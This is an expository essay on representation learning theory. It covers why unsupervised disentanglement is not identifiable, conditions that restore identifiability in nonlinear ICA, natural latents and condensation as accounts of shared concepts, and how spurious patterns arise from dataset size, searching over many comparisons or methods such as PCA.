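Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each variable separately and preserve the order of its values. By the chain rule, the derivative of output i with respect to input j is therefore the matrix entry A_ij times some positive numbers, so it is not zero, because A has no zero entries. Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many such matrices by taking a vector w of length 1 and setting A = I − 2wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The square of the first entry of w is a number α between 0 and 1/2, and the squares of the other entries are equal and add up to 1 − α. Each α gives a different matrix with no zeros.

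If two latent variables are uniform between 0 and 1 and the matrix is the 45-degree rotation, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after step 2, (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.18) at the end. Raising only the second latent variable from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both outputs, giving (0.97, 0.50). Each output is still exactly uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so the kurtosis test that detected the straight rotation of a square can't detect this curved one.

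To apply the theorem to learning, suppose a decoder turns z into images. A second decoder can apply the inverse of f and then run the first decoder, so it turns f(z) into the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the images give no reason to prefer z or f(z). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, point out that even an infinite dataset would not help.

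Counting the bits needed to describe the decoder could break the tie, but which decoder is shorter may depend on the description language. The theorem also does not imply that the shorter decoder uses the real latent variables.

### Twelve thousand networks

When Locatello and colleagues ran their experiment, the leading methods for disentanglement were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent values. Its training loss penalises poor reconstruction and any difference between those distributions and a fixed prior, usually independent standard normals. That prior has the same rotational symmetry as the example above. The variants add or strengthen penalties meant to separate the latent variables cleanly.

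The researchers trained 12,600 networks, using six such methods at six penalty strengths each on seven datasets, with 50 seeds per setting. The images showed simple shapes, cars or toys, and the researchers knew the true factors behind each one, such as shape and position. They used the same architecture and optimiser throughout and scored the networks on six published measures of disentanglement.

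On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A model with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

Measures of disentanglement require the true factors, which a real user would not have. Locatello and colleagues therefore checked whether scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and training loss, could identify the good runs. They found some correlations but no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one dataset and using them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed.

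These results are from 2019 and concern small networks and toy images. They don't show that the theorem explains the failures, since some runs may have trained badly. But the training loss had no clear relation to disentanglement, as we would expect if entangled and disentangled solutions can reach similar losses.

### What restores identifiability

Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs inductive biases in both the method and the data. Most proofs since then either add information about how the records differ or restrict the function that mixes the sources.

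In a time series, independent sources are independent across time lags as well as at each moment, whereas a false pair is usually dependent across lags. In the rotated Gaussian pair, for example, z₁ might change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one time step and the next, while z₂ has a correlation of only 0.1. At any single moment, u and v are uncorrelated. But u now and v one step earlier have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, which shows that they are not the original sources. If both sources had the same correlation over time, the −0.4 would become 0. An early proof for nonlinear mixtures, from 2014, therefore required every source to have a different pattern of correlation over time. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka replaced that condition with the requirement that each source depend strongly enough on its own past and be sufficiently non-Gaussian. The sources' order,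 signs and scales remain undetermined, and each scale may be stretched unevenly as long as its values stay in order.

**Changing conditions.** The sources may instead behave differently in different segments of the data, as when a financial market goes from calm to volatile. Suppose both Gaussian sources have variance 1 in the first segment, and the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in the second. The rotated pair is uncorrelated in the first segment but has a correlation of −0.6 in the second.

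For nonlinear mixtures, Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that compares the log density of the same data point in two segments. Each log density contains a term for how the unknown mixing function stretches space. The mixing function is the same in both segments, so subtracting one log density from the other removes that term and leaves a weighted sum with one simple function of each source. With more segments than sources, and enough variety in how the sources change, these equations determine the functions of the sources up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can then separate. The basic version of the proof assumes that the analyst knows where the segments begin and end. The analyst may also recover only some function of each source. In the simplest models this is the square, which gives the source's size but not its sign.

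Any observed variable that changes the distribution of the sources, such as the patient or country a record comes from, can replace the segment number as the auxiliary variable. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) assume that the sources are independent given this variable, and that it affects them strongly and in sufficiently different ways. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary values from randomly matched pairs. With unlimited data, the classifier's hidden units recover the sources up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one.

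**Paired views.** A second recording of the same sources can replace the auxiliary variable, for example when two instruments measure the same brain activity. The second recording must have enough variation of its own, affecting each source separately, because an exact copy would add no information. As before, the order of the sources and an invertible rescaling of each one remain undetermined.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that comparing classes of observations can identify the hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough. The proof doesn't assume a particular type of concept or a particular form for the function that generates the data. If the classes are not diverse enough overall, local comparisons still identify some of the concepts, but the others may stay mixed together. For example, if the red objects in a collection are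 exactly the round ones, no comparison within it can separate redness from roundness.

Other proofs need no extra information but restrict the mixing function f. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes sparsity, roughly that each source influences only some of the observables, and proves that the sources can then be recovered up to order and a separate rescaling of each. A restriction can also be too strong. If f must preserve all distances and angles locally, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so the problem is no longer nonlinear.

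Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, give a recent proof of this kind that relies on sharp corners. They assume sources like the Laplace distribution, whose log density consists of two straight lines that meet at a peak. They also assume that f is real analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for networks built with common activation functions such as tanh. Such a function cannot create or remove a corner, so the learned variables must have corners exactly where the true sources do. They prove that this fixes the sources up to order, sign and shift. The four-step construction is no longer a counterexample because its first step, the conversion to percentiles, is not real analytic. The slope of that conversion is continuous at the peak, but its curvature jumps there.

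Manring and Huang acknowledge that, on any bounded region, a flexible smooth network can approximate the functions they rule out as closely as one likes. They conclude that some sources with a bounded range are identifiable in theory but not in practice. Competing models can fit almost equally well, and a finite dataset may be too small to reveal the difference.

### Recovery up to a linear map

For language models and many classifiers, a weaker guarantee requires no assumptions about sources at all. Such a model turns its input x into a vector f(x), holds a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as the next token, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing any output y with a reference output y₀ gives

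log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models assign the same probabilities to everything, the left side is the same for both. If f(x) has M dimensions and there are M outputs whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent (the diversity assumption), this gives M linear equations. Solving them shows that the second model's f(x) equals the first model's multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) credits the theorem to Roeder and colleagues (2021) and applies it to a family of models that includes autoregressive language models.

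A linear map can still rotate, stretch and mix the individual variables, so two such models can differ in every coordinate. But if a linear probe can recover a property from one model's vectors, another linear probe can recover it from the other's.

The theorem applies only when the probabilities match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose output distributions are very close in Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's data with the other's code), but whose representations are highly dissimilar and related by a nonlinear map. Representations can therefore differ much more when code lengths are nearly equal than when they are exactly equal.

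*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the same model again gives the same representation up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the latent variables that generated the data. The paper proves that when a model's outputs are statistically identifiable, its intermediate layers are nearly identifiable in the same sense, up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation, and that linear ICA can remove most of this remaining ambiguity. Experiments on pretrained models were consistent with the theory. But agreement between runs is not evidence of structural identifiability, since a shared inductive bias could lead every run to the same wrong variables.

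Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks trained to classify do recover the real latent variables up to a linear map. Their argument assumes that the map from latent variables to the network's representation is invertible, and that all the latent variables matter for the task. To separate the individual variables, they turn to sparse coding, which has uniqueness conditions of its own. They also describe the idea that real data come from a definite set of latent variables as somewhat controversial. (Work on natural latents avoids it by comparing two models with each other rather than with a true generator.)

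### Is real data the arbitrary case?

The impossibility theorems allow any smooth function to generate the data, but real images come from objects, light and cameras. Locatello and colleagues themselves say that real generative processes may have structure that a method could exploit, and that some models may naturally converge on the true latent variables rather than an entangled alternative.

This is a good objection to reading the theorem as proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But it doesn't show that any particular method has the right bias, and in the 2019 experiment six methods designed for disentanglement did not reliably have it. A user who relies on an assumption to recover latent variables can also be no more confident in those variables than in the assumption.

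Finding independent components in unordered data is no evidence that independent sources exist, because the height-and-weight construction always produces some. Data from several conditions allow a test. In the linear case, an analyst with two segments can always find combinations of the observables that are uncorrelated in both. With a third segment, this generally fails unless the same sources lie behind all three. Components that stay uncorrelated across many segments are therefore evidence for the model.

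Passing such a test would still not show what the components mean. If the choice of scanner varies independently of the disease, it is a real source of variation in a hospital's images, and a method with every guarantee above may recover it first.

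## When must two good models of the same data share their concepts?

We can compare two learned models with each other instead of comparing one with the process that generated the data. If both predict the data equally well, can we translate one model's concepts into the other's?

Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while having radically different internal structures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine is known for the worry that we may therefore be unable to match the concepts of one to those of the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, contrast this indeterminacy with everyday experience. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to choose among all the meanings that fit, so they must rule out nearly all of those meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that two models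 share concepts in this way.

### Mediators and redunds

Alice and Bob each build a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or two batches of measurements. Both models give the observables the same distribution, but Alice explains them with one latent variable and Bob with another. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent variable is a function of his.

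A latent variable mediates between two observables, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent once we know its value. The latent variable then accounts for everything the two have in common. For two rolls of a die with an unknown bias, the bias is a mediator, because once we know it, seeing one roll doesn't help us predict the other. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latent variables to mediate, since a generative model is normally supposed to explain why its observables are related.

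A redund is a variable that we can compute from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is a redund over small patches of a photograph if every patch shows some of the paint.

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks far apart are nearly independent given the temperature.

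Their first theorem is that every mediator determines every redund. Suppose Λ is a mediator and R is a redund, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once we fix Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both always equal R, and two variables can be independent and always equal only if they are constant. Fixing Λ therefore fixes R.

This gives Alice her guarantee if her latent variable is natural. Her variable is then a redund, and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers however strange the rest of his model is.

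Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem is that no other kind of latent variable has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so hers must also be a function of X₂. That makes it a redund, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, since Bob's latent variable may contain much that Alice's lacks, as it does when he uses all of X₁. If both variables are natural, however, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

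### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Write H(R|Λ) for the average number of bits it takes to state R to someone who already knows Λ. It is zero when Λ determines R. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still share up to ε_med bits once we know Λ, and that either observable alone leaves up to ε_red bits of uncertainty about R. Then

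H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately a redund, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so only about 6% of the possible biases leave much doubt about the median. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

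The median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share nearly four bits of information about the bias, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits.

A lemma in the paper's appendix extends the bound to models that make slightly different predictions. If Bob's model needs δ more bits per record than the true distribution would, his latent variable mediates between the real observables to within δ bits. A natural latent in Alice's model therefore still carries over to Bob's when the two models predict almost equally well. By contrast, two networks with nearly equal predictions can have very different internal vectors.

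But this protection is weak for rare properties because it is measured in bits. A property present in one record in 1,000 has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits, so Bob's model could ignore it and still come within that many bits per record of the best possible score.

### Natural latents in the 20-column table

In the 20-column table, columns 1 to 10 repeat the coin flip A and columns 11 to 20 repeat B. A is natural over columns 1 to 10 because each of those columns determines A, and once we know A, they give no further information about each other. B is natural over columns 11 to 20 for the same reason.

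No variable is natural over all twenty columns. A redund would have to be a function of column 1 alone, which contains only A, and also of column 11 alone, which contains only B. Since A and B are independent, only a constant qualifies, and a constant doesn't mediate between columns 1 and 2.

These results treat every column as a separate observable. Combining columns into larger observables changes them.

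| Observables | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Columns 1 to 10, taken separately | A |
| Columns 11 to 20, taken separately | B |
| All twenty columns, taken separately | None |
| Two blocks: columns 1 to 10 and columns 11 to 20 | Only a constant, because the blocks share nothing |
| Two blocks: odd columns and even columns | The pair (A, B) |

When the blocks are the odd and even columns, each block determines both bits, and the pair (A, B) mediates between the blocks. The same is true of (A, A XOR B), since either pair can be computed from the other. Natural latents are unique only up to an invertible relabelling. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob hold the same two bits of information, but Alice may represent them as (A, B) and Bob as (A, A XOR B).

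The theorem does not apply to the two groupings that tie at 11,000 bits, because they make different predictions and neither label mediates between all the columns.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation deals with the parts more directly. It organises the data into several latent variables and labels each one with the observables it contributes to.

Abram Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains the idea with an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. A notebook on differential equations might carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If its contents were copied into a separate notebook for each subject, the clerk would fetch the same text twice whenever a guest asked about both. If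 everything were merged into one large notebook, the clerk would fetch irrelevant text for every narrow question. In ordinary compression, the only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched when a guest needs everything at once.

In the mathematical version, Λ_S is a latent variable that contributes to a set S of observables. We must be able to reconstruct each observable from the latent variables that contribute to it. A query Q is also a set of observables, and its conditioned score is

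score(Q) = the sum of H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose set T strictly contains S), over all S that overlap Q.

The score uses conditional entropies because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, so a specific notebook doesn't need to repeat what the general ones contain. A simpler version of the score adds up the unconditioned entropies instead. Neither version can fall below the entropy of the queried observables. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score reaches that lower bound for every query.

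Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely. A general latent variable encodes which kind of coin it is, and a specific one encodes each flip. Encoding the kind of coin takes one bit. A flip also takes one bit on its own, but only 0.47 bits once we know the kind of coin. A query about a single flip therefore has a simple score of 2 bits and a conditioned score of 1.47, against an ideal of 1. If each observable is a batch of ten flips, the conditioned score for one batch is 5.690 bits and the ideal is 5.687. The gap is small because ten flips almost always reveal the kind of coin, so encoding it separately adds almost no bits beyond the ideal.

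Two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for perfection:

1. Each latent variable is a function of every single observable it contributes to. This is the redundancy condition again.
2. Given the more general latent variables above it, each latent variable is independent of all the others that are not below it.

Two perfect condensations of the same observables must agree on each latent variable taken together with all the more general ones above it. For any set S of observables, the collection for S in one model determines the collection for S in the other, and vice versa. Natural latents are a special case, with one shared latent variable at the top and the details of each observable at the bottom.

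Two models can agree on collections of latent variables without agreeing on each variable. Suppose every entry in columns 11 to 20 recorded both A and B, while columns 1 to 10 still recorded only A. A would then contribute to all twenty columns, and the latent variable specific to columns 11 to 20 could be either B or A XOR B. Both choices would be perfect. The theorem would match the collections {A, B} and {A, A XOR B} without singling out B.

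When the scores are only close to ideal, some of the information in a latent variable may have leaked into its neighbours, so we may need a somewhat larger collection of latent variables from one model to recover a given collection from the other. The remaining error depends on how far the scores exceed their lower bounds and on any dependence between latent variables that the hierarchy does not explain.

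### A price for the wrong parts

In the original 20-column table, condensation separates two codes that ordinary compression leaves almost tied. The scores below are in bits per record.

| Latent variables | Query: columns 1 to 10 | Query: columns 11 to 20 | Query: all columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A for columns 1 to 10, B for columns 11 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A for all columns, A XOR B for columns 11 to 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
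| (A, B) as one variable for all columns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A for columns 1 to 10, each other column stored separately | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The pair (A, A XOR B) reaches the lower bound for the whole table. But to answer a question about columns 11 to 20, a user must fetch and combine both bits, although those columns contain only one bit of information. This extra work does not depend on the choice of programming language, and it does not shrink as records are added.

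This improves on comparing total description lengths, but it assumes that guests ask several questions at once. Demski finds the tagging system artificial and says this assumption is difficult to justify except by the results it allows. If guests asked only one question at a time, a separate notebook for each answer would require the least retrieval, and there would be no shared concepts. He suggests counting storage as well as retrieval, since separate notebooks take up more room. The theory also ignores computation, so a clerk may do any amount of work to derive an answer from a short notebook.

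### Who divides up the observables?

Suppose we replace each entry in columns 11 to 20 with its XOR with the entry ten columns earlier. The new table contains the same information, because applying the same operation again restores the old one. Columns 11 to 20 now repeat A XOR B, which has become the natural latent over them. B is no longer natural over any single column, and a model that uses A and B now needs two bits to answer a question about columns 11 to 20.

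Recodings like this can occur in ordinary data. If A records whether a patient's blood pressure was high last month and B records whether it is high this month, A XOR B records whether that status has changed. One clinic might store both readings, and another might store last month's reading and the change, so a different pair of variables is natural in each clinic's table. This resembles the choice between green and grue, except that the clinics are choosing columns rather than words.

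Smaller changes don't affect which variables are natural. We could store each pixel of a photograph as amounts of red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and lightness. If the conversion loses no information, the same variables remain natural over the pixels, because relabelling the values within one observable affects neither mediation nor redundancy. Only a recoding that mixes information from different observables can change the result.

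Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree, or come to agree, on some way of dividing the data into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables separated in time or space, although the proofs don't require this. Two observers with similar senses may well share such a division, which would satisfy the assumption, but the theorems don't explain where the division comes from.

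Eisenstat was aware of the same difficulty. According to Demski, Eisenstat used the term "given variables" instead of "observable variables" because dividing observations into variables already puts a conceptual frame on them. Demski recommends thinking of the given variables as questions we are interested in. He also says that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming that one representation is universally correct. But once the given variables are fixed, Eisenstat's mathematics does single out a correct set of latent variables, up to relabelling.

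### When the conditions fail

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent once we know that common value. A little noise is enough to break this. If 1% of the entries in the 20-column table flip at random, columns 1 and 2 will sometimes disagree, and all four combinations of their values occur. A function of column 1 can then always equal a function of column 2 only if both functions are constant.

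An approximate natural latent can still exist despite the noise. A single noisy column leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about A, while a block of five leaves less than 0.0001 bits. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so treating the rolls as two batches of 500 will probably give a much better guarantee than treating each roll as its own observable.

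Another gap concerns latent variables that keep some randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell first built their theory on these stochastic natural latents, which give weaker guarantees. In the online version of *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open. (The exact case is easy.)

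Condensation can also fail badly. Take a table with three columns, A, B and A XOR B. Any two columns are independent, so only a constant latent variable can be a function of each of two columns separately. A perfect condensation would have to store the columns separately, which takes three bits per row, although each row contains only two bits of information because any two columns determine the third. Putting everything into one shared latent variable reduces the total to two bits, but then looking up a single column requires reading two bits instead of one. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, which arises when two variables share more information after we learn a third. Columns A and B share no information until we learn A XOR B, after which each determines the other.

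### Matching one concept with several

Some cases fall between perfect agreement and failure, with concepts that correspond only loosely. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk of 1,000 steps, each to the left or right at random, where the observables are the positions after each step. Once we know the position at step 500, the earlier and later positions are independent, so that position can serve as a latent variable for the whole walk. We can divide each half at another step in the same way.

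A second model could just as well make its first division at step 480. Knowing the position at step 480 reduces the uncertainty about the position at step 500 from about 5.5 bits to about 3.2, so the two top-level latent variables are not equivalent. But the second model also makes finer divisions. If these include steps 499 and 501, knowing both of those positions leaves only half a bit of uncertainty about step 500 on average. Each latent variable in one model thus corresponds to a small group of latent variables in the other.

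This is still substantial agreement, since the models describe the same walk at similar scales. But a good model need not contain "the position at step 500" as a separate concept.

A picture of a tree presents a similar difficulty. One latent variable might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a single branch. If the tree were vastly larger than the branch, we could learn the tree's shape without looking at the branch. When they are closer in size, information about the branch is also information about the tree, so the boundary between the two concepts is less clear.

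The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours, is an even harder case. Near a critical temperature, the magnets form patches of every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones, so there is no gap between scales where the concepts could be separated. Physicists simplify such systems by replacing blocks of magnets with averages, and they can choose the blocks in many ways. It is still an open question how closely the agreement theorem requires two such summaries to match.

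### Natural or merely convergent?

The theorems describe what follows if a natural latent exists. Wentworth's broader natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the world and the systems that learn from it. As the LessWrong topic page *Natural Abstraction* presents it, the information about a system that matters far away is usually much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of learners should then arrive at approximately the same concepts.

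*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's work, argues that people often conflate two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well. Either could be true without the other, since learners might share concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or natural latents might exist that many learners never use.

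Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, which suits a system that can pass only a little information from one part of a prediction to another. It is also the largest possible redund, which suits a system that must still work when individual inputs are lost. Both reasons are plausible, but neither proves that a learning algorithm will find natural latents, and the paper does not claim to prove this.

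The 2023 review calls the evidence from neural networks mixed. It also points out that learners that kept the same information could still differ in their concepts. One system might track a gear's rotation speed and temperature, while another might keep only a weighted sum of the two. Gradually changing the weights would give a continuous family of slightly different concepts, but the hypothesis requires learners to use a roughly discrete set. The review also reports Charlie Steiner's suggestion that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful.

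*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the expectation that many different cognitive systems will converge on the same abstractions. Its author acknowledges that it overlaps with an earlier post that called natural abstractions observer-dependent. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis sometimes reply that many systems don't share abstractions. This concession makes the hypothesis easier to believe but harder to test, unless they also say which systems should agree.

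A more modest alternative, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, is based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water, although their ancestors looked very different. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they evolved a different shape. Learners may likewise develop similar concepts when they face similar data and pressures, such as a need to save memory. If so, the match may depend on details of how the learners are built.

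Most findings that support natural abstractions also fit this weaker view, since both predict that similar learners will agree. The two views differ on what happens when the learners or their circumstances change. An image classifier and a person may agree on thousands of ordinary photographs of apples, yet a slight alteration that the person barely notices can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. Their concepts of an apple are therefore different, even though they matched on the ordinary photographs.

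## Can meaningless patterns compress as well as meaningful ones?

The theorems on identifiability and natural latents assume that the distribution of the data is known. A researcher has only a finite sample, and chance, the way the data were collected and the method of analysis can each introduce meaningless patterns. Chance patterns almost never shorten a description once it has to specify them. Patterns introduced by the method sometimes do. Artefacts of data collection are real regularities in the data, so they compress it as well as any others, and sometimes better than the patterns the researcher was looking for.

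### Regularities that size alone produces

*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses Ramsey theory, the mathematics of when order must appear, to show that any large enough dataset contains regularities, even if a random number generator produced it. The paper responds to Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, who claimed in 2008 that with enough data science could do without theories.

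Van der Waerden's theorem shows that, for any positive whole number k, every long enough string of 0s and 1s contains k evenly spaced copies of the same digit. Nine digits are enough for k = 3. The eight-digit string 01100110 contains no such trio, but adding a 0 creates one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 creates one at positions 3, 6 and 9. An analyst who saw an event recur at such regular intervals might take this for a law, although every string of that length must contain a pattern of this kind.

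Ramsey's own theorem applies to relations between things. Among any six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers. This is because any one of them, say Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with Ann, or all three are strangers to one another. The same argument, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, covers the other case. The general theorem applies to any rule that sorts groups of n items into a fixed number of classes. For any size we choose, a large enough collection contains a subset of that size in which every group of n falls into the same class. The rule could be any test for correlation, sensible or not.

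Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. Their argument relies on the fact that few strings have short descriptions. For example, the probability that a random string of 2,048 digits can be compressed by 13.6% is below 10^(−82). Almost all possible databases are therefore random, yet they still contain every regularity that the theorems guarantee.

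This is a sound answer to Anderson, but it shows less about real databases than the paper's title suggests. Real databases are not random draws from all possible ones, and text and photographs usually compress a good deal. Ramsey's theorem also doesn't determine which class the uniform subset falls into. If the classes are "correlated" and "uncorrelated", the guaranteed regularity may be a large set of unrelated variables. And the guarantees need enormous amounts of data. Ronald Graham conjectured a bound for van der Waerden's theorem that is far below what mathematicians have proved, but even under his bound it could take as many as 2^100 digits to guarantee ten equal digits at equal distances.

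These regularities don't make a description shorter either. A string of nine binary digits has 16 possible trios of equally spaced positions, and the repeated digit can be 0 or 1, so stating which trio occurs takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits and saves only three digits. Stating the trio cannot shorten the description every time, because every nine-digit binary string contains such a trio and no code can shorten every string.

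### A limit on lucky codes

A more useful result covers data from any source. Suppose the data x come from a distribution P, and a rival code, fixed in advance, implies a different distribution Q. The two code lengths are −log₂ P(x) and −log₂ Q(x). The no-hypercompression inequality is

Pr(the rival code is shorter by at least k bits) ≤ 2^(−k).

The rival code saves k bits or more on exactly those datasets for which P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) Q(x). Summing both sides over these datasets shows that their total probability under P is at most 2^(−k) times their total probability under Q. The total under Q is at most one, so the total under P is at most 2^(−k). Grünwald's limit on compressing coin tosses is the special case in which P makes every sequence equally likely.

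The inequality requires a code fixed before the data arrive, and a two-part code meets this requirement even if the sender searches for a good model afterwards. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the language for describing models, and the total length includes L(model), the number of bits needed to state whichever model the sender picks. The inequality therefore holds for the model chosen by any search, even one through a billion models, but it is no longer guaranteed if L(model) is left out.

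The comparison has to be with the true distribution, because two wrong models can differ by many bits by chance, as the two groupings of the 20-column table did.

### Twelve perfect matches

Suppose a biologist records 5,000 yes-or-no measurements for each of 20 patients, and every entry is an independent coin flip. The table has 20 rows and 5,000 columns, so storing it uncompressed takes 100,000 bits. The probability that any two given columns match in all 20 rows is 2^(−20), about one in a million. But there are 5,000 × 4,999 / 2 = 12,497,500 pairs of columns, so we should expect about 12 exact matches.

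Each match lets the sender leave out a column, which saves 20 bits. But the sender also has to state which pair matches, and picking one pair out of 12,497,500 takes about 23.6 bits, so every match makes the description 3.6 bits longer. Listing the 12 pairs in no particular order takes 254 bits instead of 283, which is still more than the 240 bits the matches save.

With 30 patients, a match would save 30 bits, which shortens the description by 6.4 bits after subtracting those needed to specify the pair. The inequality limits the probability of this to about 1.2%, which agrees with the expected number of matching pairs, 0.012. If two columns record the same thing, each additional patient saves another bit, while the number of bits needed to specify the pair stays the same.

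A program that ranks pairs of columns by their correlation would report all 12 matches as perfect. It might also give each a p-value, the probability of so good a match by chance, of about one in a million. That would be correct for a pair the biologist had picked beforehand, but the program looked at 12.5 million pairs. Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction), which here gives about 12, far above any threshold for significance. Multiplying a probability by 12.5 million is equivalent to adding 23.6 bits to the description length, so the correction and the two-part code apply the same penalty for the search.

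Many unsupervised methods, including k-means and autoencoders with the usual loss, also leave out the bits needed to describe the model, though less obviously. A large enough network could store the 12 matches, or even the whole table, in its weights, and its loss on these patients would fall. Its loss on new patients would not improve, because their two columns in a matched pair agree only half the time. A similar omission occurs when an analyst tries 50 combinations of columns and cluster numbers and reports only the best result, since no single run counts the bits needed to specify that choice.

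### Clusters and waves that the method supplies

Splitting a featureless cloud of points into two clusters looks good by the usual score, the average squared distance to the nearest centre. If the points follow a standard normal distribution along one axis, splitting them at zero reduces this score from 1 to 0.36. A code that treats the residuals as Gaussian then needs about 0.73 fewer bits per point, but each point also needs a one-bit label, so the description becomes 0.27 bits per point longer. Even an ideal code for the residuals would save only the one bit that the label adds, so the split does not compress the data, although it lowers the squared distance.

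Principal component analysis (PCA) can produce an artefact that goes undetected even when the full size of the compression is counted. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Keeping the first few components compresses the data, and no other linear summary with the same number of components has a lower squared error. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn described artefacts he called phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that PCA returns wave-shaped components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another.

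Consider many recordings of noise in which nearby moments resemble each other. How strongly the values at two moments s and t vary together depends only on the gap between them, so we can write the covariance as c(t − s). The principal components are the patterns over time that the covariances rescale without changing their shape, and waves have this property:

Σ_s c(t − s) cos(ωs) = λ(ω) cos(ωt).

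The equation holds exactly if time is circular and approximately for long recordings. The number λ(ω) is the variance the wave accounts for. Smooth noise changes slowly, so slow waves account for the most variance and come first.

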